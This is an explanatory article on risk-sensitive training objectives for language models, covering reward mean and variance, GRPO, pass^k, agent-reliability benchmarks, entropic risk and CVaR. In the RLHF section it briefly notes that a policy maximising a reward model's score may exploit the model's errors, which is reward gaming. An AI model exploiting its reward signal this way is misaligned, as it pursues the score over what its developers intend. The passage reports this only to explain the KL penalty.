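# Risk-sensitive objectives for language models: trading expected reward against its variance

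## What are the mean and the spread of a language model's reward?

A risk-sensitive objective for a language model is a training goal that depends on both the model's average reward and how much that reward varies. The reward is a number that scores an answer. It varies even when the question stays the same, because language models choose their words partly at random and may give a good answer one time and a poor one the next. Standard training maximises the average reward. A risk-sensitive objective also penalises the spread, usually by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance. Investors have long judged portfolios in this way. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares nine measures of spread, most of them familiar from finance, for use in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system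 learns from the scores its attempts receive.

### From a prompt to a score

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule that chooses actions. A language model's policy, written $\pi$, is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this set-up as much simpler than the classic one of a robot or a game player, because the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response usually counts as one action, and a single score arrives at the end. An agent that works through many steps may receive several rewards, and the return is their sum. When there is only one score per run, the return is the same as the reward.

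When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Most requests can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses based on human or AI judgments of which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is based on this method. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages: fine-tuning on good examples, training the reward model on preference labels, and optimising the policy against that reward model. Risk-sensitive objectives change the third stage.

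A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that maximises its score alone may end up exploiting its errors, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The usual precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and to charge the new policy for moving away from it. The charge is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The standard objective is then

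$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $D$ is the set of training prompts, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further to increase the reward.

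The KL divergence is itself an average, taken over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Liu and colleagues use this to write the objective as the average of a single quantity per response,

$$G(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If the new policy makes a response four times as likely as the reference policy did, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with $\beta=0.1$ the response's reward falls by about 0.14. The deduction differs from response to response, so $G$ and $r$ have different spreads, and it matters which spread an objective penalises. Researchers using checkable rewards often drop the KL term, which makes $G$ equal to $r$. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) do so in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, citing work in which removing the term gave faster convergence and better results.

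### Mean, variance and standard deviation

Suppose a model answers one prompt four times and the reward model scores the answers 6, 7, 7 and 8. A second model's four answers to the same prompt score 1, 9, 9 and 9. Both models have a mean reward of 7, so we can't tell them apart by the mean alone.

The variance can. It is the average squared distance from the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r]=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r])^2\big].$$

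For the first model the distances are −1, 0, 0 and 1, which gives a variance of 0.5. For the second they are −6, 2, 2 and 2, and the variance is 12. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.71 for the first model and 3.46 for the second, and it has the advantage of being in the same units as the reward. (These figures treat the four scores as the whole distribution. As estimates from four random draws, variances computed this way come out a quarter too low on average, which is why statisticians often divide by $n-1$ in place of $n$.)

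*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance for a single policy, prompt and reward model. It also gives an equivalent definition, as half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn independently from the policy. The variance therefore measures how much the rewards differ among responses that the policy is likely to produce.

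Two properties of the standard deviation and the variance matter when either is used in an objective. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither, but multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies the standard deviation by $c$ and the variance by $c^2$. A variance of 12 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, and Razin and colleagues normalise theirs before comparing reward models. Neither measure shows whether the extreme rewards lie above or below the mean. Rewards of 5, 5, 5 and 13 have the same mean and variance as 1, 9, 9 and 9, though the outlier is high in the first set and low in the second.

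When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean reward on a single prompt determines the variance. A model that passes with probability $p$ has a mean reward of $p$ and a variance of $p(1-p)$, so two models that both pass 90% of the time both have a variance of 0.09. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half, and it is zero when the model always passes or always fails.

### Where the spread comes from

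Rewards can differ for several unrelated reasons, and papers use the word "variance" for all of them. The cases differ in what stays fixed while the reward changes.

| Source of spread | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the model | Prompt, policy and scorer | The response |
| Differences between prompts | Policy and scorer | The prompt, and with it the average reward |
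| Randomness in an agent's environment | Task, policy and scorer | What tools, websites or simulated users return |
| Disagreement among reward models | Prompt and response | The model that gives the score |
| Several goals | Prompt and response | The quality being scored, such as helpfulness or safety |

The last two rows concern a single response. They would remain if the model gave the same answer every time.

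Sampling is the most familiar source of within-prompt spread. The temperature setting controls how readily the model picks tokens other than the most likely one. At temperature zero the spread should disappear, but in practice some remains. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) attributes this to the software that runs the models, where floating-point rounding, parallel computation and the batching of requests all introduce small differences. A rounding difference that changes an early token can alter the rest of a long run. For the model Qwen3-32B in one agent framework, the variance between identical runs was higher at temperature zero (1.2%) than at temperature 0.6 (0.7%).

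Differences between prompts are another matter, because some questions are simply harder than others. A result from probability theory, the law of total variance, separates the two:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[r]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_y[r\mid x]\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathbb{E}_y[r\mid x]\big]}_{\text{between prompts}}.$$

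The first term is the variance of the reward on each prompt, averaged over prompts. The second measures how much the mean reward differs between prompts. An example with two equally common prompts and pass/fail rewards shows why the split matters.

| Model | Success rates on the two prompts | Mean reward | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
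| A | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Models A and B have the same mean reward and the same total variance. A always solves one problem and never solves the other, so asking it again gives the same result. B solves each problem half the time, so only B has within-prompt spread.

Model C is the same as model A, except that it fails one time in five on the problem A always solves. Its within-prompt variance is higher, at 0.08 rather than 0, but its total variance is slightly lower because its mean rewards on the two prompts are closer together. An objective that penalised total variance heavily enough would therefore score C above A, even though C is worse. Liu and colleagues' risk-averse objective avoids this by measuring risk separately on each prompt and then averaging over prompts.

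Using a learned reward model is another reason to be wary of the between-prompt term. If the training data only compare two responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt changes none of the comparisons. Part of the difference in average score between two prompts may therefore be an accident of training.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) applies the same law to benchmark results. He calls the within-question part "prediction noise" and the between-question part "data noise", and looks at the difference in score between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise in that difference was prediction noise at temperature 0.8 and data noise at temperature 0.2. The total was about the same at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature mainly changed the kind of noise, much as moving from model B to model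 A would.

When a language model acts as an agent, its environment adds randomness beyond the model's own sampling. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists delays, rate limits and unstable responses from outside services as separate sources of variation. Standard reinforcement learning also separates the two, writing the probability of a whole run as the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for what happens next. Training can adjust only the policy's probabilities. Although an agent cannot make an unreliable service reliable, it can learn to call a different one, so a penalty on spread may still reduce this variation.

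The scorer can be random as well. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, repeated complete runs three times for two models and found standard deviations in the success rate of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When an AI judge rescored fixed runs three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. With three repeats of each, it is hard to tell which source of variation is larger.

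Small numbers like these describe the average over a whole benchmark, and averaging over many tasks hides the spread on each one, so they don't show that an agent is reliable. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on each of 400 independent tasks, the standard deviation of its overall score would be only 2.5 percentage points.

### How GRPO uses a group of samples

Many current systems train on rewards with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and each gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each one. The original version then divides by the group's standard deviation, though some later versions don't. The result is the response's advantage, a signed weight. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With the division, the rewards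 1, 9, 9 and 9 above give the poor answer an advantage of about −1.73 and each good answer about +0.58. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the comparison provides no training signal for that prompt. Lambert explains that GRPO saves memory because the group average replaces a separate model that older methods train to predict the reward.

### Noise in the gradient is something else

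Many papers on training language models promise "variance reduction", by which they usually mean reducing the variance of the gradient estimate, not of the reward. The gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the objective rises fastest. Computing it exactly would require every possible response, so training estimates it from a sample. Different samples give different estimates, and gradient variance measures how much those estimates vary. Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing gradient variance with reward variance, and note that "variance" more commonly refers to gradient variance in reinforcement learning.

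*Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a typical attempt to reduce gradient variance, which it defines as the average squared distance between the estimated gradient and the true one. It uses a better baseline, the number that training subtracts from each reward before using the result as a weight. Groups are small (16 responses or fewer per prompt, and four in the paper's own experiments on mathematics), so a group's average reward is a noisy estimate of the prompt's true mean. The method blends this average with the average over the rest of the batch, giving the batch more weight when within-prompt variance is large compared with the differences between prompts. It therefore uses both terms of the law of total variance. The objective is still expected reward, and the gradient estimate is still right on average because the baseline for each response does not depend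 on that response. The method makes training steadier, but it does not favor a consistent model over an erratic one with the same expected reward.

Doubling the number of independently sampled prompts in a batch halves the variance of the gradient estimate but doesn't change the variance of the policy's reward. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) found that, for the same total number of responses, sampling eight per prompt gave noisier gradients than sampling fewer per prompt on more prompts. The within-prompt and between-prompt parts described in that paper are parts of the gradient's variance, not the reward's.

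The variance of the reward can affect how quickly training raises its mean. *MMR1* (2025) derives that, once training subtracts a prompt's mean reward, the prompt's reward variance is the only feature of the prompt that controls how widely its gradient samples scatter. Razin and colleagues prove that low reward variance can also slow learning. If a reward model barely separates the responses that a policy is likely to give, the objective is nearly flat around that policy, so training progresses slowly. In their idealised account of training, with exact gradients and tiny steps, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average within-prompt variance at the start. Cutting that variance by a factor of a thousand, with everything else equal, makes the lower bound on training time ten times longer.

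## Why does spread matter if average reward is already high?

An average summarizes many attempts, but people often rely on a single attempt or need every attempt in a long series to succeed. Two agents can both pass 90% of their attempts at a set of tasks and still differ in how consistently they pass each task. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of passing any task on each attempt, while a steady agent always passes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. If each agent tries every task eight times, the erratic agent passes all eight attempts on about 43% of tasks ($0.9^8$), and the steady agent does so on 90%.

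### Passing once and passing every time

Two measures separate such agents. pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If an agent passes task $t$ with probability $p_t$, then averaging over tasks gives

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}_t\big[1-(1-p_t)^k\big],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\mathbb{E}_t\big[p_t^{\,k}\big].$$

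Suppose two agents each have an average success rate of 90%. The steady agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the erratic agent has a 90% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. With one attempt, both equal the average success rate. With eight, both stay at 90% for the steady agent, but the erratic agent's pass@8 is almost 100% and its pass^8 is 43%.

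The case of two attempts ties these measures directly to the variance:

$$\text{pass}^2=\mathbb{E}_t[p_t]-\mathbb{E}_t[p_t(1-p_t)],\qquad \text{pass@}2=\mathbb{E}_t[p_t]+\mathbb{E}_t[p_t(1-p_t)].$$

The within-prompt variance of a pass/fail reward is $p_t(1-p_t)$, so pass^2 equals the average reward minus the average within-prompt variance. Requiring an agent to succeed twice in a row is therefore a risk-averse objective, with a weight of 1 on the variance. pass@2 adds the variance instead of subtracting it, so it favours spread.

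The right measure depends on what happens to a failed attempt. If a program can check several attempts and keep a good one, pass@k is the relevant measure and spread can help. If each attempt takes effect at once, as when an agent issues refunds, pass^k is closer to what the operator needs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an operator can route tasks around an agent that always fails on the same ones, but not around one that fails unpredictably. This advantage depends on the operator finding out which tasks fail. The steady and erratic agents are equally good for someone who asks once and can't tell the hard tasks from the easy ones.

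### What happens when agents repeat a task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used the 165 questions in its validation set. The second was τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They used only the 26 of its 50 airline tasks that earlier work had verified as free of errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

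Their February draft covered 14 models. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about that draft, gave outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. The formula behind those scores had a mistake, which Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains. It gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so the old score amounts to the share of tasks on which the agent either passed every time or failed every time. The corrected score for a task is

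$$(2\hat p-1)^2=1-4\hat p(1-\hat p),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that passed. Five passes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Averaged over both benchmarks, the corrected scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. The rise from the old range reflects the new formula (along with new models and repairs to the test software), so it is no evidence that agents became steadier.

The corrected score is a rescaled within-prompt variance, so it can be used to estimate how often an agent would pass twice in a row (pass^2). On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60. The observed variance is therefore (1 − 0.60)/4 = 0.10, or 0.125 after correcting for the small sample of five runs. Subtracting 0.125 from the accuracy gives a pass^2 of about 50%. The same calculation works for the other agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

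| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Estimated pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79.2% | 0.84 | 74% |
| Highest overall reliability | 68.5% | 0.84 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 50% |
| Least accurate | 12.9% | 0.84 | 8% |

GPT-5.5 trails the agent with the highest reliability score by 6 points on a single attempt and by about 13 points on two in a row. Roughly half of the variance in its pass/fail results comes from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest from some tasks being harder than others. Its record on τ-bench is better: Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows an accuracy of 79.5% and an overall consistency of 0.84, against 0.61 on GAIA. (Overall consistency also counts how similar an agent's actions and costs are from run to run.)

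Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* reports that, in the February figures for GAIA, accuracy rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by about 0.03. The newest models on the tracker by late November 2026 (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) were all more accurate than their predecessors, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. However, "reliability" here combines consistency with other measures, such as whether an agent can predict when it is likely to fail and whether it can handle reworded instructions and faulty tools. A penalty on within-prompt spread targets only consistency, so the gap between accuracy and reliability can't all count as evidence for such a penalty.

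Identical runs also ended differently in *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites. The study happened to include two sets of runs that should have been the same up to the end of the first attempt. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one set and failed in the other. If a task passes with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the variance. The within-prompt variance is therefore about 0.06.

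More capable models sometimes give much more consistent results. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had models diagnose the causes of software failures. One coding agent solved 62%, 69% and 76% of cases in three passes with the weaker model, Luna, and between 86.7% and 87.8% with the stronger model, Sol. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents decided whether a set of financial data showed that returns were predictable. On data with no real pattern, three newer models reached the same conclusion in all three runs for 70% to 85% of samples, compared with 45% for the older Qwen3-32B. Even so, differences between runs on the same data accounted for 26% to 46% of the variance in the newer models' decisions. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency did not steadily improve with size, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones,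 or more so. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

A high average limits spread, but the spread that remains can still matter over several attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming in a photograph. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly, their average score fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They got at least one answer right in every family.

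Occasional, scattered errors are enough to produce a fall of this size. Four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right about 89% of the time. But we can't attribute the whole gap to within-prompt spread, because the variants are different prompts. A model that always misread one picture and always read the other three correctly would fail the family requirement without any randomness. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that were hard for models, keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

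### Different words, same result

Two runs can produce differently worded answers and still earn the same reward. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as looking up a contact or scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models. Final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, yet 77.1% of runs were correct.

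Yagubyan found that agents were correct more often when the tools they called, and the order they called them in, varied less. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical sequences, agents were correct 90.2% of the time when similarity was at least 0.90 and 61.2% of the time when it was lower. Variation in the details passed to the tools, such as the wording of a search, had no clear relation to success. These are correlations, and ambiguous tasks may cause both varied tool use and mistakes. Still, they suggest that an objective aimed at reliability should measure spread in the reward and leave the wording free to vary.

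Some variation in content matters even when no single answer is correct. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked for the main themes in 1,000 customer comments and matched themes by meaning, so that a change of wording wouldn't count as a change of theme. For two runs that return $K_1$ and $K_2$ themes, with $M$ in common, they measured

$$\text{theme churn}=1-\frac{2M}{K_1+K_2}.$$

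When Claude Opus 4.8 worked directly from the comments, its average churn was 0.765, which means that two lists of five themes had about one theme in common. Churn fell to 0.104 when an agent using the same model drew on a stored classification of the comments. This improvement came from redesigning the system around the model, with no change to any training objective. Bagal and colleagues did not measure whether the steadier answers were better.

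### The best average may already have no spread

If agents keep getting more accurate, a separate concern for spread may become unnecessary, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think current agents are far from that point. In their view, unpredictable failures would stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Even an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 independent attempts without a failure.

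There is a stronger, mathematical version of the objection. Take one prompt, suppose that each response always gets the same reward, and leave out the KL penalty. The average reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\le \max_y r(x,y).$$

A policy's average reward equals the highest possible reward only when the policy puts all its probability on responses with that reward. Its spread is then zero, so a penalty for spread doesn't change its score. The penalty cannot raise the score of any other policy, so the same policies are best whatever its size. The best policy may still choose at random among equally good answers. In this setting, ordinary training for average reward would make the policy as reliable as a risk-averse objective could.

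Real training departs from this setting in several ways, and some of them give a risk-averse objective more to do than others.

The KL penalty is the most direct departure. With it, the best policy for a prompt is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This follows from rewriting the penalised objective as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Every response that the reference policy could give keeps some probability, including the bad ones. If the reference policy passes half the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy passes 88% of the time. Subtracting the variance of the reward, with a weight of 1, would move the best success rate to about 98%. But cutting $\beta$ to about 0.25 would have the same effect, so in this example the penalty on spread achieves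 nothing that a weaker KL penalty couldn't.

It also matters whether the objective penalises the spread of the reward $r$ or of the KL-adjusted reward $G$ from the previous section. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the formula for $G$ gives $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response, so $G$ has no spread at the optimum, even though $r$ does. Penalising the spread of $G$ therefore does not change the best policy, and the objection applies in full.

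Spread also matters because training is usually incomplete. Language models rarely reach the optimum on their training prompts, and they must also answer prompts they never saw in training. With pass/fail rewards, the average and pass^2 then weight improvements differently. Raising a task's success rate by one percentage point adds the same amount to the average whatever the starting rate. The effect on pass^2 is roughly proportional to the starting rate, so a small gain on a task the model already completes 90% of the time counts about nine times as much as the same gain on one it completes 10% of the time. A penalty on variance can therefore direct limited training towards making the model more reliable on tasks it already does well, with less progress on hard tasks.

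Penalizing spread is less effective at removing the last few failures. If a model passes a prompt 99% of the time, a group of eight sampled answers contains no failure 92% of the time. All eight answers then get the same reward, so GRPO, which learns from reward differences within a group, gets no signal. The spread estimated from those answers is also zero, so the penalty doesn't add any.

Some evidence suggests that training for consistency need not reduce performance. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for taking actions with the same meaning across independent runs. This improved final task progress in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, and reduced relative variation in progress in seven. Relative variation was the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it can fall simply because the mean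 rises. The results show that consistency and performance were compatible goals for these models, which had room to improve on both.

Sampling temperature adds spread after training ends. Suppose a model must make one decisive choice and favours the right option by 99 to 1 at temperature 1. At temperature 2 the odds fall to about 10 to 1, and at temperature 0.5 they rise to about 9,800 to 1. Reducing this spread by lowering the temperature takes much less work than retraining, but it helps only if the model already favours the right option. Otherwise the model makes the mistake more often.

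A random environment creates a trade-off between average reward and spread that training cannot remove. Suppose an agent can choose between two booking services. One always leads to a reward of 7. The other leads to a reward of 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, for an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. Training for the average favours the riskier service. An objective that subtracts the standard deviation favours the dependable one once the weight on the standard deviation exceeds 0.25. The user then gives up one point of average reward for a guaranteed result, which may be worthwhile if a reward of 0 means a missed flight.

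### Low spread can mean failing every time

The least accurate agent on GAIA had the same outcome consistency as the most accurate, 0.84, because most of its tasks failed on every run. Abichandani and colleagues likewise treat consistency as independent of correctness. A consistency score is therefore hard to interpret without the average, and an agent that never succeeded would satisfy an objective that rewarded only low spread.

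An objective that includes average reward can still rank certain failure above occasional success if it also penalizes spread. Suppose an agent passes a hard task 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Subtracting the standard deviation with a weight of 1 gives −0.2, while an agent that always fails gets 0. Subtracting the variance with the same weight gives 0.01, which correctly ranks the agent that sometimes succeeds higher. With a weight of 2, its score falls to −0.08, below that of the agent that always fails.

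## How can an objective weigh average reward against spread?

Write $\mu$ for the mean reward of a policy's responses to one prompt and $\sigma$ for the standard deviation. The two simplest risk-sensitive objectives, mean-std and mean-variance, are then

$$J_{\text{std}}=\mu-\lambda\sigma,\qquad J_{\text{var}}=\mu-\lambda\sigma^2.$$

The risk weight $\lambda$ is the amount of average reward worth giving up to remove one unit of spread. A positive $\lambda$ makes the objective risk-averse, and a negative $\lambda$ makes it risk-seeking, meaning that spread raises the score. Ordinary training is risk-neutral, with $\lambda$ equal to zero. With many prompts, one can compute the score for each prompt and then average the scores.

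An objective can also give each part its own weight, as in $w_1\mu-w_2\sigma$ with $w_1$ above zero. Dividing every policy's score by $w_1$ gives $\mu-(w_2/w_1)\sigma$ and leaves the ranking unchanged, because $w_1$ is positive. The ranking therefore depends only on the ratio $w_2/w_1$, which is $\lambda$. For example, weights of 2 and 1 give the same ranking as weights of 1 and 0.5. The overall size of the weights does matter when there is a KL penalty. Doubling both weights while keeping $\beta$ fixed has the same effect on the ranking as halving $\beta$.

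### Changing the scale of the rewards

The standard deviation is in the same units as the reward, so $\lambda$ in the mean-std objective is a pure number. In the mean-variance objective, the meaning of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards. We can see this by dividing every reward by 10 in the booking example from the previous section, where the dependable service always gets a reward of 7 and the risky one has a mean reward of 8 and a standard deviation of 4.

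| Objective | Scale of rewards | Dependable service | Risky service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-std, λ = 0.3 | 0 to 10 | 7 | 6.8 |
| Mean-std, λ = 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.68 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.1 | 0 to 10 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Mean-variance, λ = 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.784 |

The mean-std objective favours the dependable service on both scales. The mean-variance objective switches to the risky one, although nothing about the services has changed. Raising its $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 restores the original choice. (If there is a KL penalty, $\beta$ has to shrink along with the rewards under either objective.)

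Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Variance*, point out that variance depends on squared rewards, which makes training sensitive to large numbers. Shrinking the rewards to steady training may change which policy is best, because the variance shrinks faster than the average. The paper proposes replacing the variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent draws of the reward. Like the standard deviation, it doubles when the rewards double.

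*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) adopts the mean-variance objective, but its training update subtracts a multiple of an estimated standard deviation instead of the variance. The paper uses the same symbol for both weights, which makes the difference easy to miss.

One advantage of the variance is that it adds up across independent tasks. Suppose a run has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. With $\lambda=0.5$ its mean-std score is −0.5, which is below the 0 from not running it. A hundred independent runs have a total mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, so their combined score is 85. The mean-std objective therefore rejects each run on its own but accepts the batch. The mean-variance objective can't do this, because the batch's score is always a hundred times the score of one run. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) derives mean-variance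 preferences from three axioms, one of which is this kind of additivity.

For an agent that collects rewards at several steps, the spread should normally be that of the total return. Some methods instead penalise the variance of the single-step rewards because it is easier to handle, and Luo and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Their agent walks through a maze, getting −1 at each step and a fixed bonus at the exit. If it always takes the same safe path, its total return never varies, but the variance of its step rewards is 10 when the bonus is 10 and about 36 when the bonus is 20. The penalty therefore grows with the bonus, even though the larger bonus adds no risk.

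### From portfolios to control theory

In 1952, Harry Markowitz proposed choosing investments by the mean and variance of their returns. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, note that Markowitz later credited the Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti with having the idea first, in a 1940 paper. In Markowitz's method, an investor finds the efficient frontier, the portfolios with the highest mean return for each level of variance, and then picks a point on it according to taste. Choosing $\lambda$ is one way to pick that point.

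Risk-sensitive control, the branch of engineering that deals with steering uncertain systems cautiously, instead minimises the average of an exponential of the total cost, so one run with a very high cost can outweigh many with low costs. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) connects this criterion to entropic risk, which is close to a mean-variance objective when risk aversion is mild.

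### Entropic risk

For a random reward $R$ and a risk coefficient $k$, the entropic risk objective is

$$\rho_k(R)=-\frac{1}{k}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-kR}\big].$$

When $k$ is positive, the exponential makes low rewards count heavily in the average, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) derives the formula from expected utility, the theory that people choose the option with the highest average usefulness to them. If usefulness follows an exponential curve, $\rho_k(R)$ is the guaranteed reward that is worth as much as the uncertain reward $R$.

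To get the form for small $k$, write $R=\mu+D$, where $D$ is the deviation from the mean. Then

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-kR}\big]=-k\mu+\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-kD}\big].$$

Expanding the exponential gives $e^{-kD}=1-kD+\tfrac{1}{2}k^2D^2-\dots$. The average of $D$ is zero and the average of $D^2$ is the variance, so the average of the whole series is $1+\tfrac{1}{2}k^2\sigma^2-\dots$. For small $u$, $\ln(1+u)$ is close to $u$. Putting these together and multiplying by $-1/k$,

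$$\rho_k(R)=\mu-\frac{k}{2}\sigma^2+\frac{k^2}{6}\mathbb{E}[D^3]-\dots$$

The first two terms are a mean-variance objective with $\lambda=k/2$. If the reward is normally distributed, the later terms are all zero and the two objectives agree for every $k$.

The cubic term lowers the score when the large deviations lie below the mean, because $\mathbb{E}[D^3]$ is then negative, and raises it when they lie above. The earlier reward sets 1, 9, 9, 9 and 5, 5, 5, 13 both have a mean of 7 and a variance of 12. At $k=0.1$ the mean-variance approximation gives both sets 6.40, while entropic risk gives 6.33 to the set with the low outlier and 6.48 to the set with the high one. At $k=1$ the approximation is inaccurate. It gives both sets 1, even though the second set has no reward below 5, while entropic risk gives them 2.39 and 5.29. *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games* (2023) describes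 entropic risk as roughly the expected value minus a penalty for deviations to lower values.

*Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) explains that entropic risk approaches the mean as $k$ approaches zero, and the worst possible reward as $k$ grows without limit. A negative $k$ makes the objective risk-seeking. Some papers, including *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022), use the opposite sign convention, so readers have to check the sign in each paper. The scale of the rewards matters here, as it does for the variance, because doubling the rewards amounts to doubling $k$.

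### CVaR, the average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For the rewards 1, 9, 9 and 9, CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ is the average of 1 and 9, which is 5, and at $\alpha=0.25$ it is 1. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary mean. The general formula, which Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, write for costs, becomes for rewards

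$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\max_t\Big\{t-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(t-R)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The best $t$ is the reward that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$, and the formula subtracts how far below it the rewards in that fraction fall on average.

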